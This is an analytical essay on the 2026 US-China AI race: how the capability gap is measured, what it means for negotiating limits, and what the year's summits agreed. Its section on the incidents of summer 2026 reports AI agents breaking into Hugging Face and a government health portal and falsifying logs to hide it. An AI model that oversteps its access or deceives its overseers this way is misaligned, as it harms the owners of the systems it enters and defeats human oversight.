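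Five well-known cases cannot settle how often negotiating from strength works, and they leave out rivalries in which nobody proposed limits. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet-American nuclear competition with the 19th-century naval competition between Britain and France, which involved no arms diplomacy. Britain usually had the stronger navy and the larger economy, so by the doctrine's reasoning it was well placed to demand limits, but it preferred to keep building.

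None of the five cases clearly supports the veil argument either. The 1952 proposal came closest to meeting the argument's conditions, because nobody yet knew whether the hydrogen bomb would work, but American officials refused to make the offer. The two sides limited missile defences partly because of the equality between them and doubts about whether the technology worked, but both had a fair idea of who was better at it.

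A strong country can also end a limit that its strength helped to create. In December 2001, when Russia could no longer afford to compete, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that it could build defences against smaller countries such as North Korea. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not stop it, and the treaty ended six months later.

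## Measurements of the gap between the United States and China

Whether a country that is behind will sign an agreement depends partly on whether it expects to catch up, and it is hard to tell what China should expect in AI. Several organisations estimate how many months Chinese AI models trail American ones, and most of their estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months. These estimates are good evidence of who is ahead now, but much weaker evidence of who will win.

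### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It measures the gap on a given day by finding when the best American model last had about the same score as the best Chinese model released by that day. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months by this measure. The gap was never below four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

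In May 2026, Epoch compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Since January, the best open-weight model had trailed by an average of four months. The average rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the older closed one, rather than plausibly match it. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

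Open-weight models and Chinese models overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6, while Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1. The best open model was therefore a fair stand-in for the best publicly available Chinese model, though it would not be if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

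The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, and found that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included two that were not public. It estimated the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. By these estimates, on a question that DeepSeek V4 would get right half the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would be right about 93% of the time.

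CAISI is part of the US government, but British testers have found similar or smaller lags. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from six months earlier. On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it matched one from four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model that month. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber abilities.

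A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if the leaders have just made a jump, as AISI says they did in cyber in April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Moonshot's new Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over the target, while the best American models did on about 20.

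By the end of the year, the estimates had settled at a little over six months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a trade press report from late November, cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between a leading Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from about December, also relays other people's measurements and gives a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

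### Why the measures disagree

Some well-known reports describe a much closer race. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, using a set of tests called LiveBench, found a record low gap of 3% in October. But in November, on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 28%.

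Percentages like these depend on how hard the tests are. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5 led by an average of only two percentage points, because both models got nearly everything right. On the three tests of abstract reasoning, cyber skills and translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 led by an average of 35 points. An evaluation could therefore report near-parity or a large gap, depending on which of these tests it used.

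Companies can also train their models for particular tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and that its own index may therefore understate the gap. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on that model, describes training for tests as standard across the industry, not just in China, with companies buying training data for the tests on which they are behind.

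Kimi K3's standing against American models depends heavily on the choice of test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Its cyber results were far worse than these figures would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, as a possible reason. Distillation may pass on some skills better than others.

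The lag may also be larger on long tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* cites results from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In those results, a Kimi K2 model from November 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about nine months older.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from when the gap is measured. CAISI and AISI compare release dates, so they measure the gap on the day a Chinese model is released, when it is smallest. If the leading US models keep improving, the gap then grows by a month every month until the next Chinese release. With a new leading Chinese model every three months, the average gap would be about a month and a half longer than the gap on release day.

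| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, Chinese models | 14 months (May 2024) | 6 to 7 months (late 2026) | Much narrower than in 2024, but close to the 2023–25 average |
| Epoch, open-weight models | 3 months (average to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| CAISI, overall ability | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | Narrower, but based on two models |
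| AISI, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (June 2026) | Narrower |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench scores | 15% (early 2026) | 3% (October 2026) | Much narrower |

The measures in months agree fairly well that China closed much of the gap after May 2024, but they give little reason to think the gap has kept closing at the same rate. The evidence that it is still closing comes mainly from the percentage scores, which are the least reliable measures. In LiveBench's own ranking, only three of the top 15 models in October were Chinese.

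The gap may also widen and narrow in cycles. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, from August 2026, describes how one company jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did and catch up. SemiAnalysis estimates that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each generation as in the one before. But even if that continued, companies that only imitate would catch up faster without ever taking the lead.

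### Computing power and chips

The American lead in computing power is much larger. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. These figures are also second-hand, and 80,000 Hours uses them to argue that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down.

China depends heavily on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just below the limits in American export rules. They smuggle others, and above all they rent time on chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. China's own chip makers lack the most advanced manufacturing machines and enough fast memory. Only about 16% of the AI chips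 that Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory.

Researchers estimate that Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones based on computing power alone. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, closes roughly half of that gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in arguing that Chinese companies rely on distillation, since tighter controls would hold back its competitors. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to copying.

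If the estimates are right, the size of the gap depends partly on American policy. Stopping distillation could push the lag towards 13 months, and ending chip rentals could push it further. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting have already led Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, to delay releases, and that the gap might grow to nine months. A government that can widen its lead has a reason to do so before it negotiates, and its rival has a reason to ask for access to chips as part of any deal.

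China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argues that this helps little without advanced chips to use the power. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian also doubts that Chinese researchers are going home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

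### Why a lag in months does not give the odds

A six-month lag means that today's Chinese models match the American models of six months ago, but China may need more or less than six months to reach today's American level. For example, Epoch's figures for early 2026 show that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on the usual measure and by eight points on the index. Epoch has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, open-weight models would need about seven months to gain eight points.

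The odds of winning also depend on when the race ends and how much the gap might change before then. Suppose that the American lead is now seven months and that it is equally likely to grow or shrink each year. The table shows the chance that the United States will still be ahead when the race is decided. The left-hand figures assume that the lead typically changes by four months a year, and the right-hand figures assume eight. (These are standard deviations of a normal distribution, and both are invented for illustration.)

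| Race decided after | Lead changes by about 4 months a year | Lead changes by about 8 months a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96% | 81% |
| 5 years | 78% | 65% |
| 10 years | 71% | 61% |

The same seven-month lead could therefore make the United States a near-certain winner or only a moderate favourite. In Moorhouse's model, a leader would accept an even split of the winnings if its chance of winning were no higher than about 92%. The illustrative treaty on limits failed above about 70%. At 96%, neither deal would be possible on equal terms. At 78%, only the even split would be possible, and at 61% both would be. A 13-month lead would raise the five-year figure in the left-hand column from 78% to 93%, just enough to rule out the even split as well.

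If Chinese companies stay close mainly by imitating American models, the gap may keep returning to about seven months instead of drifting. If it settles there and typically varies by three months, the United States would have about a 99% chance of being ahead at any given date, however distant, so there can be little doubt about who will lead even when the gap is small. The theft of a model's weights could close the gap overnight, but the thief would still need chips to run the model and ideas for the next one.

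The country that finishes ahead may not win, because a decisive strategic advantage could require a lead of some size, say at least 12 months. If it does, and the race ends in five years with the lead changing as in the left-hand column, the United States would have about a 29% chance of a decisive win and China about 2%. In the remaining 69% of cases, neither would win decisively, so both countries would have less at stake.

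However, if AI speeds up its own development, a short lead could become decisive. At the current pace, a seven-month lead equals about eight points on Epoch's index. If AI made progress ten times faster, the leader could gain about 80 points in the seven months before its rival reached the same stage. By comparison, the frontier rose by 33 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The United States would also have far more chips to run AI researchers on. This is the strongest reason to think that today's American lead might be decisive, but it depends on how large the speed-up would be, which nobody knows.

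Unreleased models make even the current gap uncertain. Epoch notes that companies do not always release their most capable systems. In June 2026, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its newest models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If American companies withheld their best models for three months and Chinese companies released theirs at once, a measured gap of seven months would mean an actual gap of ten. Chinese companies or government laboratories could be hiding progress too, and outsiders cannot calculate the actual gap without knowing how much each side is holding back.

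Forecasts could in principle give the odds of winning the race, which measurements of the gap do not. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* says a Chinese company could reach first place on a major public leaderboard, but gives no probability. Even a good forecast of that event would be of limited use to a negotiator, since a model can top a leaderboard for a month without changing who wins the race. A negotiator would need to know how likely anyone is to gain a decisive advantage and, if someone does, how likely it is to be the United States.

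### Has the opening for agreement already closed?

Some argue that it is already too late for an early agreement because the United States is so clearly ahead that the veil of uncertainty has lifted, and it has no reason to insure itself against losing. Others argue that it is too late because China has come so close that neither side dares to slow down. A narrowing gap should make the eventual winner less certain. This helps agreement if the veil argument is right, but in several race models it also tempts rivals to act first.

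The figures favor the first argument, but only moderately. American companies almost certainly have the best public models, and every estimate of the lag in months puts the United States ahead. But the lead in models is about half what it was in May 2024. If the outcome was uncertain enough for a deal then, the gap in models alone is no reason to think it has since become too certain. The gap in computing power is a better reason to think so, because the American advantage there is large and the United States is trying to protect it.

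Support for the second argument is weaker because most of the narrowing happened before 2026. The danger it describes may still be real, because a lead of six or seven months is too short for the United States to stop alone for a year and be sure of staying ahead. But Chinese companies that learn from American models would probably slow down too if the Americans stopped producing better ones, so an American pause might reduce the lead by less than the length of the pause.

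The answer also depends on what "lead" means. Both governments know that the United States has the best public model, though its lead is modest. The American lead in computing power is large enough to make Washington reluctant to accept equal limits, but China could narrow the gap if it learned to make better chips or the United States sold it more chips.

Public tests provide very little evidence about military use. The cyber evaluations come closest, and they show the United States ahead, but they cover commercial models attacking simulated or isolated targets, so they do not show what either country's armed forces can do. This leaves uncertainty about position, which in most of the theoretical models makes racing worse or agreements harder to check.

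If leading means having a prospect of decisive strategic advantage, the outcome is still open. The United States looks like the favourite, perhaps a strong one if AI soon speeds up its own development. That would make equal limits hard to obtain without concessions to the United States, but would still allow a deal in which the likely winner keeps most of the gains. If the race lasts a decade, or if nobody can gain a decisive advantage, much more equal terms are still possible.

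The two governments may define leadership in AI differently. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that Washington defines it by computing power, stock market value and test scores, while Beijing looks to how widely its economy and public services use AI. Each could believe that it is winning by its own standard. The published figures also allow both sides to be optimistic, since an official in Washington can cite CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4, and one in Beijing can cite the developer's estimate of two months.

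More measurement would not necessarily settle how large a lead the United States needs before it can negotiate from strength. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the country should get further ahead so that it could slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

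## What governments and AI companies say and have agreed

Nobody in Washington told Qian how large a lead would be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known supporters of getting ahead first, had already written in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it would matter greatly whether the United States led China by one or two years or by only one or two months. A long lead would give the United States time to slow down and make its systems safe. The lead that testers measured in late 2026, six or seven months, falls between the two.

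### Getting ahead first

Aschenbrenner thought an early treaty was fanciful. He argued that in a close race, both governments would know that falling a few months behind could mean losing for good, so either might break the treaty and rush to build superintelligence. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal only once it was clearly going to win. Under the deal, the United States would promise to share the peaceful benefits and stay out of China's internal affairs, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

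This is an almost pure case of negotiating from strength. His objection to an early treaty is also consistent with the race models, in which rivals that are nearly equal have the most to gain by cheating. But his own deal depends on the winner keeping a promise that the loser can no longer enforce, and on China waiting calmly for the offer while it falls behind.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he added that a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI systems could help build better AI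 systems.

In 2017 Amodei warned that competition between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, recalls the warning in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, mid-2025), which criticizes the policy Amodei later supported. He argues that nobody can set up worldwide safety rules without China, and that American attempts to hold China back prevent it from taking part. Triolo also fears that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from.

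The two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI in 2026, the same year Washington tightened its chip controls, which partly contradicts his first argument. But they have not agreed on safety rules, so he may still be right about agreements that go beyond talks. His second argument, which resembles Powell's account of preventive war, is still untested.

### Amodei's turn to pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves. He called for three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment.

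The essays of 2024 and 2025 proposed offering rivals terms after the democracies had pulled ahead. Under the new proposal, companies and governments would cooperate while the race is still going on. In 2025, the danger of AI speeding up its own development made a lead look valuable, but in the new proposal it is a reason to slow the leaders down.

None of the three steps depends on not knowing who will win, so this does not amount to accepting the veil argument. Pacing may even suit a company that is ahead, much as a pause often suits the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model. The evaluators are the only step a company can take alone, and they restrict how it works more than how fast it goes. The other two need agreement from competitors and governments, and the American government had different priorities.

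### American officials on the lead

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI and compares it to the space race. Its international chapter recommends selling American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international organisations. Another chapter recommends that agencies prepare for domestic AI incidents. The plan does not propose negotiating limits on AI with China.

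Ten months later, during the May summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks with China, told CNBC (2026) that the United States could discuss AI with China because the United States was "in the lead". Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), a blog post that quotes more of the interview, reports that he also doubted the same discussions would be happening if China were that far ahead.

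So Bessent does tie talks to an American lead, as the doctrine recommends. But his remark was only about holding talks. The protocol he described was meant to cover best practices and keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. It would not oblige either government to slow down. He was also speaking to an American audience that had a political interest in hearing that the United States was negotiating from a position of strength.

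His other statements that year were about keeping America's lead in AI. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, two weeks before the next summit, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

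President Trump has cited America's lead in AI as a reason to refuse restrictions. When he agreed to an alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after Xi Jinping's visit ended, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

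In November, however, Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot", and in the same answer said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he added the condition that the rules must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Within two months, he had both refused guardrails and offered to discuss them, each time believing that the United States was ahead. The gap had not changed much in between, at least on the measures that express it in months.

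Changes at home may explain more. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes growing technology outages that led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and midterm elections in which voters from both parties opposed unrestricted building of data centres. His cabinet was also divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of selling chips to China and Bessent taking a harder line. The bargaining models describe Trump's administration poorly because they treat a government as one person with one estimate of its chances.

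### What Beijing says

Chinese officials present China and the United States as equals. According to the state news agency Xinhua (*习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, 2026), Xi said at the White House on 24 September that both countries were major AI powers. He said they competed but had even more scope to cooperate, and that each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He proposed that they continue their dialogue on risks and benefits, work together against misuse, and keep the technology under human control.

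Xi's remark about guarding against each other probably refers to American chip controls. If so, China is asking for access to technology while offering to talk about safety, much as the laggard does in Stafford and Trager's model. Unlike the laggard, Xi did not publicly offer to stop or slow anything in return.

Most of this position is older than the current talks. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China already called for AI to remain under human control and objected to countries using technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025, a few days after the White House published its action plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Over this period the gap between Chinese and American models widened and then narrowed again, while Beijing's public position stayed much the same. Its official statements therefore provide little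 evidence that China becomes more willing to negotiate when it is clearly behind, though governments often say one thing in public and another in negotiations.

Chinese commentators have welcomed the talks but have been vague about limits. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) said that the meeting had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. Shenzhen News' *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026), a commentary on the September summit, called dialogue between the two leading AI countries a blessing for humanity. Neither suggested that China or the United States should accept a cap on its AI development.

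Beijing carefully avoids ranking the two countries in its official accounts of the November summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) reports Trump as saying that the United States was very strong and that China was very strong too. Trump made his claim to be leading "by a lot" to an American broadcaster. China wants the whole relationship to be based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and a treaty that openly placed it second would be hard to reconcile with that. Japan's navy resented a treaty that ranked it below its rivals after 1922.

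### The September agreement in both texts

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks between their governments on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, a few days after Trump left Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first of these talks seems to have taken place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. China's commerce ministry described it as the first exchange on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話*.

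Including AI in the trade talks makes it easier to exchange concessions on different subjects, which Kolstad thought more practical than direct payments. It also makes it harder to tell what motivated any agreement, because the same officials were discussing tariffs and farm purchases.

At their September summit, the United States and China established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. These results come from the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not imply that the systems exceed human abilities.

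The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), gives the same two results, in plainer wording, as the seventh of its eight points. The two sides would set up a China–US AI dialogue, hold the next round in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents.

The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly over the term "super intelligence". In the American account, both leaders agreed to use it. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording.

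Neither text restricts the development or use of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan also reports that the United States had asked the G20, a group of large economies which it was due to host in December, not to govern AI.

An incident channel could still be useful, but it needs a lot of work. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Triolo told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system that made large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and employ technical staff to handle the warnings.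 A government that built all this would learn more about its own companies, which could help it enforce a limit later.

### What Shenzhen added

Bessent lowered expectations before the next summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and misunderstandings. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that this came with no commitment to slow AI development. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

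Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails".

The military understanding is the closest the two governments came to agreeing on a limit in 2026. A rule that kept humans in charge of major attacks would restrict how armed forces use AI, and it could require them to give up a real military advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. In September, the American Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

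But there is very little to hold either government to. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Xinhua's account contains only a general call by Xi to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither had defined a major action, for example, or said whether a human who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would count as involved. Outsiders would also find it almost impossible to check whether either side was complying.

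An earlier statement was firmer than the 2026 understanding but covered fewer weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

The guardrails are even vaguer. NBC asked Trump what he meant when he said that at least minimal limits would be a good thing. He replied that he and Xi had not discussed the definition, according to 張 (2026), *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, a report for a Hong Kong news site. At the APEC meeting, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

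| Meeting in 2026 | What the leaders agreed | Official text | Limit on developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold government talks on AI | Confirmed by China's foreign ministry | None |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments' lists of results | None |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military actions, and future "joint guardrails" | No written terms | None |

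It is unclear whether the round of dialogue promised for November took place. Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump and Xi agreed there to draw up an action plan for their countries' relationship, and the plan might later include AI. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, they were expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami, which had not yet taken place at the end of November.

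### The incidents of summer 2026

A simpler explanation for these agreements is that recent incidents involving AI frightened both governments. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report on the Shenzhen talks, also mentions break-ins at American government websites and says that other AI developers have reported similar incidents.

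Triolo suggested that one likely use of the September channel would be to report an AI agent that had gained unauthorised access to systems in either country, as had just happened in these incidents. According to Stan, the United States proposed the alert system at the talks before the summit. An agent that escapes from an American company could damage a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one, so both governments gain from a warning whichever country leads in AI.

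They cannot be why the talks began, because Trump and Xi had already agreed to a dialogue in May. A broader worry about dangerous capabilities might explain the talks. The best models' cyber skills had jumped in April, and in May the South China Morning Post (2026) described growing concern in both countries about the misuse of powerful systems. Bessent's wish to keep such systems from non-state actors also supports this explanation. The military understanding does not seem to be a response to the summer's events either, because Biden and Xi had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons two years earlier.

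Fear did not produce limits either. Trump refused to slow AI development in September, when the break-ins were still recent and well known. The break-ins seem to have given a specific subject to talks that had already been agreed. But a channel for talks requires so little of governments that almost any theory would predict one.

Beijing also had reasons to be friendly that were unrelated to AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that China needed to stop a spiral of export controls and saw Trump as its best hope. The trade truce between China and the United States was due to expire on 10 January. Xi may have agreed to talk about AI partly to protect these other interests.

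### Whether beliefs about the lead made a difference

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the state of the AI race is the obstacle to cooperation. VOA reports his view that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

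The doctrine of negotiating from strength predicts this of a follower that still hopes to catch up. It suggests that Washington should widen its lead until Beijing gives up, and November's chip restrictions could serve that purpose. But McGuire's view is an inference about what Chinese leaders believe. It could explain the lack of limits only if China were the side holding out, and there is no public sign that the United States has offered China a limit.

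Most of the objections on record come from the leader, the United States. Trump would not accept guardrails in September, Kratsios ruled out global governance, and Bessent repeated after the Shenzhen summit that the United States "must stay ahead". This fits the veil argument better, which implies that the side that knows it is ahead will resist. It also resembles the hydrogen bomb decision of 1952, when American officials made no offer.

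China has not been tested in the same way. Its calls for human control commit it to nothing specific, and it has not publicly proposed a specific limit that would slow its own companies. If the United States offered to cap computing power at present levels, preserving the American advantage, China might well refuse and prove McGuire right.

Comparing 2026 with 2024 does not settle whether uncertainty about who will lead makes agreement easier. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Epoch's measure of the gap peaked at 14 months. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no limits. In 2026, with the gap about half as large, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. A supporter of the veil argument could see this as progress, and a supporter of the strength argument could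 answer that neither occasion led to a real restriction. By 2026 the United States also had a different president and AI systems had become far more capable of causing harm, and either change could help explain the agreement.

Statements by American officials raise a harder problem for the veil argument. In November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent had already said that nothing else would matter if China won. Both statements are close to Moorhouse's assumptions. Under those assumptions, a government should accept even an equal split as insurance unless it is more than about 92% sure of winning.

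Neither man has suggested anything of the kind. They may be more confident than that, although it would be odd to call an outcome with a chance of a few per cent the country's biggest risk. They may be less cautious than the model assumes. Most likely, they do not believe that China would share its gains if it won, so the insurance would be worthless to them and only staying ahead would protect them. Uncertainty about who will win does not make agreement easier for two governments that expect each other to cheat.

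Bessent found one way around this in November. Asked how the United States could both limit military AI and win the race, he told CNBC that these were "two very different" matters, and that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". If both governments see it that way, a restriction has the best chance when it doesn't affect the race, because then neither needs to know who is ahead before agreeing to it. Trump described the opposite case on his way home from China. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that he liked the idea of limiting nuclear arms, but thought it would be very hard for a leader with 4,000 warheads to offer to give up half.
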